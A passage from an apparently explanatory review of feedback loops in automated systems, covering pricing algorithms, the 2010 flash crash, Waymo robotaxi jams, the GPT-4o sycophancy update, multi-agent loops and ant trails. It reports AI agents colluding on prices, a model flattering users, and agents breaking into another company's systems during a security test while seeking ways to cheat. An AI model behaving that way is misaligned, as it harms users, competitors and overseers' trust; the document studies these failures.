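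This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only forecast demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The increase also began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. However, the researchers could not inspect the software, and the owners may have changed its settings during that year.

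Simulations and tests show that such an outcome is possible. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020), simple learning programs settled above the competitive price without communicating, by answering a price cut with a temporary price war. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, groups of three to eight agents with equal costs agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could exchange private messages.

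### People who learn from models

People now read a great deal of text written by language models, which learn from people's writing. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector of machine-written text on 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. It took the articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train models. By late 2024, the detector classified about half of new articles as mostly machine-written, and the share then levelled off.

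Detectors make mistakes, and nobody can verify how most of these articles were written. Older pages also remain online, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out, so half of new articles is much less than half of the available text.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on what people think. They suggest that models absorb common beliefs, repeat them to users, and absorb them again from what the users write. In logs of conversations with GPT models, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. They expected this drop, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks as soon as it is released, and the logs alone are not enough to separate these causes.

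A laboratory experiment provides firmer evidence that bias can pass from people to a model and back to people in such a loop. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. After seeing the network's answers, new participants went from answering "sad" about 50 per cent of the time to about 56 per cent.

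A three-point bias in the first group became a bias of about six points in people who had started with none. The bias did not grow this way when participants saw other people's answers instead of a program's, and an accurate program improved their judgement. The experiment completed one cycle with a deliberately simple task, so it shows that amplification can happen but not how far it goes in daily use.

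### What observation cannot settle

When a system is not randomly assigned, as with the petrol stations and the chat logs, its users may differ from other people in ways that also affect the outcome. Random assignment solves this problem for individual users, but it does not show what would happen without the loop, because treated and untreated users of one platform may share a model that trains on both groups. Suppose a campaign raises use by 5 per cent among treated users, and the retrained model raises it by 3 per cent among everyone else. A comparison of the groups would show a difference of about 2 per cent and miss the rest of the increase.

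A feedback loop is even harder to judge from its own records once it has settled. Data collected under a stable model, as Perdomo and colleagues define stability, generally do not show how any other model would have performed if deployed. A feed that has reached this point may appear to match its users' tastes perfectly even if it produced those tastes.

Outside researchers also see only part of the loop. The video platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how large the boost was. Gauthier and colleagues could work without X's cooperation because X let its users choose their feed, but only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end. A company could measure what retraining adds by keeping one group of users on a frozen model while a second group, in a separate market, used a model that kept learning from them. Only the company can run that comparison, because it controls the model and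 the training data.

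## Reports of single incidents

An incident report traces one failure from its first cause to its end, often with records that only the operator or an official investigator can obtain. One sound report proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory and shows the order in which things went wrong. It cannot show how common the failure is, because people write up the spectacular cases and nobody counts the loops that stopped before anyone noticed. The people who know most about an incident also tend to have a stake in how others see it, so a second account is valuable.

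### A textbook for 23 million dollars

The two booksellers in the opening example had real counterparts. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described on his blog how a member of his lab had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on how flies develop, from Amazon. Used copies started at about $35, but the only two sellers with new copies were asking $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the prices for several days and found that once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's.

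Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268. At one round a day, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second seller's price then fell to $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had noticed the high prices.

This was an interaction loop between two programs that did not learn. Any markup above 0.17 per cent by the second seller would have made the prices climb, and a price ceiling in either program would have stopped them. Eisen never saw the programs, but two ratios that hold to several decimal places leave little doubt about the mechanism. His account of the sellers' motives is more of a guess. He thought the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival, and that the second had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's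 if an order came in.

People noticed the loop because a biologist happened to need that book. The same thing may have happened to other unpopular books without anyone noticing.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, reconstructs the event. The fall began in the market for the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large companies. Prices had been falling all day over worries about European debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

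1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was to supply 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell them again.
3. These resales raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
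4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The weak point was the link between volume and the speed of selling. High volume usually means that there are many buyers, but here the same contracts counted again each time they changed hands. Suppose other business contributes a volume of a per minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. The volume V then follows

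V(t+1) = a + 0.09·m·V(t)

which is the rule x(t+1) = a + b·x(t) with b = 0.09·m. If buyers keep what they buy, m is 1 and the program adds only about 10 per cent to the volume. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles 82 per cent above a, and if m exceeds 11.1, it grows without limit. A selling rule that was harmless among patient buyers could therefore become dangerous among traders who resold at once. Like the booksellers' programs, the selling program followed a fixed formula and did not learn.

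The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too sharply, so that a person could check for errors. These pauses protected each firm but together removed most of the remaining buyers and sellers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades were priced at least 60 per cent above or below the prices of a few moments before. The exchange's own pause worked better because it stopped everyone in that market at once and gave buyers a chance to return.

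The regulators had detailed trading records, but their 2010 report does not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with manipulating the E-Mini market through large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

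On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and then waits for the answer. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left some cars standing in streets that were already congested.

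Waymo (2026) added times and totals in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) presents the city's own records. The following sequence combines the two.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 noon | Some traffic signals are already dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
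| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

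The cars kept working for hours before the delays began, as expected when a queue reaches its capacity. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Few cars wait long if 18 requests arrive each minute, but if 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to reach the front. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

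The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might require freeing particular cars first. If ten cars stand in a line and only the front one is unsure about the junction, only an answer to that car will free the line. Smith also speculated that a poor system for sorting the requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would have.

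Most of this was an overloaded queue, not a deadlock, because the cars were waiting for the assistants but not the other way round. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority.

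Waymo and the city disagree about how much harm the stops did. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the total does not measure its cars' effect on traffic. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its records miss many more because its staff had more urgent work. The length of each stop would help settle the question, but Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars obstructed traffic.

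Waymo's hotline for clearing the blockages was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

Cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended the service, and the city's reports peaked in the next two hours. Cars with passengers still had to finish their trips, and empty ones had to park or return to their depots, often across the same dark junctions. Some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power. The company brought the cars back in waves and resumed service in most areas the next day.

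Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. The second change addresses the cause, because the confirmation requirement dated from the company's early deployment and had become a bottleneck for a larger fleet. Neither change would help much if cars needed assistance for some other reason.

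### The jam of 4 July 2026

Six months later, crowds came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, whose closure left fewer ways out. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power in the road and had to be towed.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes what amounts to a positive feedback loop. Cars in the jam used up their batteries and stopped in the roadway, which made the jam worse. Each dead car delays the traffic behind it, so other cars may run out of charge too. Waymo employees and the authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to move the cars out of the way.

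The loop probably affected only cars that were already low on charge. If a stationary car draws 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it uses 6 kilowatt-hours in a two-hour jam, or about 7 per cent of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that "several" cars ran flat, far fewer than the dozens that stalled. An operator could therefore weaken the loop considerably by keeping cars with little charge away from large events.

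Other cars may have stopped because they could not get help. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications stays stuck. He added that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time. The same bottleneck occurred in December, with a different trigger.

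Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its cars, but the mayor wrote that cars immobilised in traffic lanes had brought traffic to a standstill (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Uber, which competes with Waymo, also blamed Waymo's cars. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) lists other causes, including more visitors than expected, many of them in their own cars. Both sides can be right if there was a positive feedback loop, in which the jam stopped the cars and the stopped cars prolonged the jam. To divide the blame, an investigator would need to know when and where each car stopped.

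### Three cars on a dead-end street

Videos of apparent stand-offs between driverless cars are popular online, but short clips rarely show why the cars stopped. One San Francisco case is better supported because Waymo confirmed it, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars had trouble during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. They appear to have touched, and both stopped. A third Waymo car came from the other direction and stopped in front of them, trapping a resident who was trying to drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes a second video, in which a Waymo employee arrives.

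If the first two cars stopped because of the contact, they were waiting for a person and not for each other. The third car was waiting for them, and the resident was waiting for the third car. One employee could then release the whole chain from the front, whereas a deadlock is a circular wait, and somebody would have to make one of the cars back up or give way. The incident looks like a deadlock from the outside because no car could move while the others stayed put.

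### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

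OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (both 2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This created a retraining loop in which users rated the model's answers and those ratings shaped the next model. According to OpenAI, several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said the ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

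A small example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when

0.6·(1 − w) + 0.9·w > 0.8·(1 − w) + 0.5·w

which is true for every w above one third. Below that weight training favours honesty, and above it training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

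The checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users are pleased, like a reward for pleasing them, does not distinguish flattery from useful answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

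People outside the loop intervened after only about one cycle, so the case doesn't show how far the flattery would have grown. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI introduced several changes at once. Measuring that effect would require training the same update without the ratings and comparing the two versions.

### Agents that kept answering

The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study ran day and night, and by default a background process prompted each one every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because a message could still trigger a reply after being answered. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, but eventually restricted it to unread emails. Under this rule,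 a message no longer triggers a reply once the agent has handled it, so the loop ends.

A loop between two agents lasted much longer. A researcher had asked them to relay messages to each other, and they kept answering for at least nine days because every reply gave the other agent a reason to write again. Laboratory conversations between copies of a model end after a fixed number of turns, but this set-up had no such limit. By the time the researchers wrote up the case, the exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 English words. At fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, it might never have reached a daily spending limit, but a limit on the number of replies without new input from a person would have stopped it.

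The study cannot show how often this happens to deployed agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and the set-up went against the software's security advice not to let several people use one agent. The researchers aimed to show that such failures exist, for which one case is enough, rather than to estimate their rate.

Agents can also influence each other without such a conversation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, and at least one cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. This could become a positive feedback loop, since each agent that joins in gives the next one more reason to join. However, Anderson cautions that the agents that found their peers' messages had probably already been looking for ways to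 cheat.

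## Comparisons with dysfunction in minds, animal groups, organisations and traffic

Descriptions of stuck AI systems often borrow words from other fields, such as agents that "dither", teams that are "dysfunctional" and models that "spiral". Such a comparison is most useful when the same equation describes both systems, because whatever follows from the equation then holds for both. It is less useful when a theory about people yields a prediction that someone has tested on a model, and even less useful when the two cases share only a name.

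### Ants that choose between two paths

Many ants leave a scent, or pheromone, as they walk, and prefer paths that already smell of it. The biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge to food with two branches. The ants used both at first but eventually settled on one. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, give Deneubourg's formula for the probability that an ant takes the left branch:

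P = (h + L)ᵃ / ((h + L)ᵃ + (h + R)ᵃ)

L and R are the amounts of scent on the two branches. The larger h is, the more scent it takes before the ants' choices differ clearly from chance. The exponent a determines how strongly they favour the branch with more scent. *The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) cites h = 20 and a = 2 for Argentine ants.

Suppose each ant adds one unit of scent, no scent evaporates, and 12 of the first 20 ants happen to go left. On average, the numbers then change as follows.

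| Ants so far | Went left | Went right | Chance that the next ant goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 57% |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 65% |
| 500 | 377 | 123 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 842 | 158 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 4,806 | 194 | 99.8% |

The right branch never gets more than 204 ants on this path. With a = 2, h + L and h + R grow at rates proportional to their squares, so 1/(h + R) − 1/(h + L) stays constant at 1/28 − 1/32 = 1/224, which keeps h + R below 224. With a = 1 there would be no lock-in, and the chance of going left would stay at 53 per cent on average. This case is equivalent to the urn model of police patrols with equal crime rates and 20 balls of each kind at the start.

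Evaporation makes lock-in harder. If scent fades at a steady rate, a small lead grows only when the two branches together hold more than 2h/(a − 1) units of scent, which is 40 for Argentine ants. This helps explain a result from simulations by Lanan and colleagues, in which ants chose among four identical food sources. On a scale from 0 (even use) to 1 (use of a single source), the median was 0.604 with h = 0 and a = 2, but only 0.026 with h = 20. Each ant added 0.02 units and a tenth of the scent evaporated at every step, so the scent stayed far too weak for lock-in with h = 20.

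A colony that has locked in to one trail may miss a better one. Suppose 1,000 ants have marked the only route when a shorter one opens. If the scent does not evaporate, the chance that the next ant tries the new route is 20²/(1,020² + 20²), or about 1 in 2,600. In a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues write that this mechanism does not let a colony switch to a shorter branch that appears later. According to *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, even if a few ants took the short cut by chance, its scent could not compete with that of the old trail.

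Ants of another species, *Lasius niger*, can escape the lock-in. Partway along the longer branch, an ant often notices that it is heading almost at right angles to its destination, and turns back. It remembers the direction without relying on the scent, so its memory provides an outside check on the loop. Crowding can also undo the lock-in. In *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008), collisions with oncoming ants push ants back to the fork, and about 60 per cent of those pushed back then take the other branch.

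A music service that recommends songs by past plays could follow the same formula. One song would take over if listeners' choices rose more than in proportion to past plays, which the service could measure.

However, the formula describes the colony's behaviour and may not describe an individual ant's. Perna and colleagues tracked individual ants and found that they turn in proportion to the relative difference in scent, (L − R)/(L + R), with no extra preference for the stronger side. In simulations with this rule, about 70 per cent of the ants still ended up on one branch. The colony's disproportionate response came from randomness in the ants' movements. Similarly, *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* describes robots that behaved like Argentine ants at forks although their program could not detect a fork. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence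 of a similar inner mechanism, which matters even more in comparisons with minds.

### Circles without a leader

Army ants are blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead. If a group loses the main trail, the ants at the front may start following those at the rear, so that the whole group walks in a circle with no leader. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) quotes the naturalist William Beebe, who found such an "ant mill" in British Guiana. It was 365 metres around and in places six lanes wide, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they do when moving to a new home. One lap took about two and a half hours.

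In an idealised mill, each ant moves to where the ant ahead was a moment before:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ₊₁(t)

and the last ant follows the first. The pattern then rotates forever, because nothing in the rule depends on food, the nest or anything else outside the circle. This is a livelock, since every ant keeps walking and none arrives. Two language models that read only each other's messages are connected in the same way, but they also change what they pass on, so the ants' equation does not predict where a conversation will end.

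Many ants caught in a mill die, but Frédéric Delsuc's *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (2003) recounts that Beebe's mill ended after two days, when a few stragglers left the circle and the rest marched off into the forest. This contradicts Futility Closet's claim that nothing can break the cycle and that the ants march until they die.

### Jams from late reactions

Traffic jams can form without an accident or a narrow stretch of road. In a model that researchers at General Motors published in 1958, each driver responds to the car ahead after a reaction time τ:

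acceleration at time t + τ = λ·(speed of the car ahead − own speed) at time t

where λ is the strength of the response. If the first car's speed swings up and down, each following car passes on a larger or smaller swing. The table shows the result for λ = 0.5 per second and swings that repeat every 12.6 seconds.

| Reaction time | λ·τ | Change in the swing per car | A swing of 1 km/h, ten cars back |
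|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 0.4 | × 0.905 | 0.37 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.75 | × 1.253 | 9.5 km/h |

Swings of every length shrink from car to car if λ·τ is below ½, but slow swings grow if it is above ½. A single driver behind a car at constant speed settles to that speed as long as λ·τ is below π/2, or about 1.57, so a test of one driver alone would reveal no problem in either row.

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues demonstrated such a jam in 2008 by having 22 people drive around a 230-metre circle at about 30 km/h. A jam formed although nothing blocked the road, and it travelled backwards through the line of cars. In 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues repeated the test with more than 20 cars and controlled the speed of one. This car damped the waves by driving steadily and letting the gap ahead absorb the changes in speed. In the best case, fuel use fell by about 40 per cent.

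An open road is a harder test, because other drivers can move into the gap. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research group put 100 controlled cars into rush-hour traffic on a motorway near Nashville. Their effect is hard to measure because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the cars.

The threshold also applies to a chain of software agents if each adjusts its activity, after a delay, in proportion to its difference from the agent ahead. Language-model agents can take minutes to respond. With a two-minute delay, λ would have to stay below 0.25 per minute, which means each agent would correct less than a quarter of the difference per minute. As in Wiener's steering engine, correcting faster can make the system less stable.

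### Symptoms that sustain one another

In *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (2017), the psychologist Denny Borsboom proposes that symptoms can cause each other, rather than all coming from one underlying disease. For example, criticism may lead to guilt, guilt to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt. The symptoms can then persist after the criticism stops, and Borsboom defines the disorder as this self-sustaining state.

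In a simplified cycle of three links, if each link passes on 80 per cent of the activation it receives, 51 per cent remains after one circuit and the symptoms fade. If each passes on 110 per cent, the activation grows by about a third per circuit until something limits it. The strength of real links is hard to measure. Miriam Forbes and colleagues reported in 2017 that symptom networks estimated from patient data replicated poorly. Borsboom and others disputed this finding.

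In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in twelve open-weight models. They chose six symptoms of depression, such as guilt, and six opposite symptoms of mania, such as lack of remorse. For each symptom, they trained a small network to find a "feature", a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies text expressing the symptom. Adding this pattern to the model's activity made it express the symptom more strongly.

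The main experiment ran for 50 rounds:

1. The model answered 30 questions about the symptoms. For each answer, it saw only its previous answers to the other 29 questions, so it could not copy its old answer.
2. In the first 25 rounds, the researchers strengthened one feature.
3. In the last 25 rounds, they left the model alone.

Strengthening one feature activated others, mostly from the same disorder, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped strengthening it. Links between depression and mania were weaker and mostly negative. The features also affected the model's decisions in simulated social situations and games. For example, strengthening the feature for negative bias made the model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive and apologetic.

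The researchers then instructed the models to answer in a normal, neutral way. The instruction worked less well when several features were active together than when only one was, even after the researchers controlled for activation strength. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the difference between joint and single activation was greater for them than for smaller models.

The models therefore behaved as the theory predicts, but other explanations remain. The loop runs partly through the text, since a model whose context contains 29 gloomy answers will tend to write a gloomy thirtieth to keep the text coherent. Lee and colleagues reply that coherence should produce the most resistance when the text expresses a single symptom, and they found the opposite, except in most models with fewer than 4 billion weights. But guilt, low mood and low self-esteem together describe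 a more recognisable character than guilt alone, and a model might stay in that role more firmly. A useful comparison would be harmless groups of related ideas, such as those about sailing. If these sustained themselves just as well, the result would concern associations in general rather than disorder.

Lee and colleagues accept that the models may have learned these patterns from human writing. They also warn against taking the results as evidence that models suffer or have clinical mental disorders. They used an artificial task and left out symptoms such as impaired attention. Borsboom co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of his theory.

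The finding may still be useful without the psychiatric interpretation. If an unwanted state outlasts its cause and persists despite instructions to stop, starting a new conversation may work better than further instructions.

### What a diagnosis adds

In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed treating harmful AI behaviour in general as psychological disorder. They argue that AI systems are becoming too complex for formal analysis, so researchers should catalogue their faults as psychiatrists catalogue disorders. For example, an agent that obtains its reward signal without doing its task would resemble an addict. Possible treatments are retraining in controlled situations, which they compare to behavioural therapy, and changing the reward signal from outside, which they compare to medication.

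The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Its definition is very broad, covering any AI behaviour that harms the agent, its surroundings or society. A trading program that deepens a crash would qualify, but the diagnosis would not help anyone repair the program. A label is useful if faults that share it respond to the same treatment. Howard's word "phobia" for a grid robot's learned avoidance suggests a remedy, renewed exposure. But the robot's list of penalties suggests the same remedy and also shows which route the robot will take.

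*'Psychotic' Markov Blankets* (Hipólito, 2023) offers a more general account of "stuck states". The word "psychotic" is not meant literally. The account builds on the free-energy principle, according to which living systems act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. A system that does this too well in one setting may become too rigid to adapt to another. Hipólito's remedy is a perturbation that temporarily increases the mismatch.

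One of Hipólito's illustrations shows a system that always moves toward the nearest of three attractors. Suppose they are at 0, 4 and 10, and the system is at 4. If a push toward 10 moves it by more than 3, it passes the midpoint at 7 and continues to 10. After a smaller push, it returns to 4. Hipólito says that a push can help, but leaves open how large it must be or what kind it should be. Engineers can't use the theory to decide what to do without a way to measure where the midpoint lies in a real system.

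Comparisons between agent teams and failing organisations are similarly untested. To study failed agent teams, Cemri and colleagues draw on research into organisations that must avoid accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They treat an agent's failure to ask for clarification, for example, as a failure to defer to expertise. But an employee may stay silent for fear of a superior, while an agent may do so because of its training or prompt, so the same remedy may not work for both. The hidden-profile tasks provide better evidence, because psychologists had already given versions of them to people and found similar results.

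### When conflicting goals help

The psychologist Mark Muraven argues in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) that an agent with a single goal is less safe than one with several, even though conflict between goals can paralyse an agent. He notes that people have many conflicting goals and rarely pursue one to the exclusion of all others. Those who do, as in addiction or compulsion, are considered ill.

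On this account, people concentrate on one goal by suppressing the others, but the suppression weakens over time, so they eventually turn to something else even if the work is going well. Muraven proposes building the same kind of fatigue into artificial agents so that no single goal can take over. A badly specified goal would then do less damage because the agent would keep switching to other goals.

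Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, also describes how progress toward one goal may undo progress toward another, so that the system wastes resources while it appears to be in balance. Conflict between goals may also paralyse the system. The system therefore needs a way to choose one goal and suppress the rest until it reaches that goal, meets an obstacle, detects something more urgent or tires.

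Fatigue, the weakening of a goal while an agent pursues it, does not by itself ensure that the agent switches between goals at sensible intervals. Suppose goal A starts with a strength of 10 and goal B with 6. The active goal loses one point an hour, the other regains one up to its starting strength, and the agent always pursues the stronger goal. After five hours, A has fallen to 5 and the agent switches to B. An hour later, A is at 6 and B at 5, so the agent switches back, and from then on it changes goals every hour. If each change takes an extra half hour, the agent then spends a third of its time switching.

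Hysteresis helps here. If the agent switches only when the other goal is at least three points stronger, it works on A for seven hours and then alternates between the goals in three-hour turns. Switching then takes up only a seventh of its time. However, both goals get equal time after the first turn, although A started out much stronger.

Conflict between goals protects an agent when the agent pursues them in turn and the results of each turn last. A robot that alternates between delivering parcels and recharging makes progress because delivered parcels stay delivered. Conflict paralyses an agent when its goals affect the same thing at the same time, as obeying the order and avoiding the danger did in *Runaround*. It wastes effort when each turn undoes the previous one, as when one program opens the windows to cool a room and another closes them to warm it.

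Taking turns limits excess that builds up slowly, but an agent may need only a single turn to do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Fatigue could also weaken a goal that should never lapse. Muraven would allow certain ethical rules to override everything else, but warns that an agent with too strong a rule against hurting people might be unable to give an injection.

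The evidence from people is also weaker than it seemed. Muraven cites extensive research showing that self-control wears out with use, but a replication published in 2016 by Martin Hagger and colleagues, with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories, found an effect close to zero. An engineer could still build fatigue into an agent, but could not assume that it has been shown to work in humans. Muraven's two papers propose the design but do not test it in an artificial agent.

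### Copies, restarts and a view inside

Researchers can run the same AI model twice from an identical start and change one feature in only one of the runs, which they cannot do with a patient or an ant colony. Perna and colleagues had to estimate the scent on the ground from where the ants had walked, but researchers with access to a model's weights can record every value the model computes. Understanding those values is harder, and users of closed models usually can't see them.

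Restarting an AI system can end some loops at once. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas nobody can return a patient to an earlier state of mind. But clearing an agent's conversation does not remove its saved files or the messages it has sent to other agents. Behzadan and colleagues add that resetting an agent is not always feasible and may also erase useful abilities. Removing only the harmful experiences could make its behaviour worse than before.

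Ants and drivers differ from one another, and a few stragglers were enough to end Beebe's ant mill. Copying agents also has a drawback, because a group of identical agents may have no stragglers to break the loop.

Natural selection has also shaped the ants' rules over a long time. Bonabeau and colleagues argue that it has favoured forms of self-organisation that help the colony, so concentrating on one path is probably useful more often than not. Newly designed agent teams have not gone through such selection. Agents also do not tire. An ant mill ends at the latest when the ants are exhausted, but nothing similar would have stopped the two agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study.
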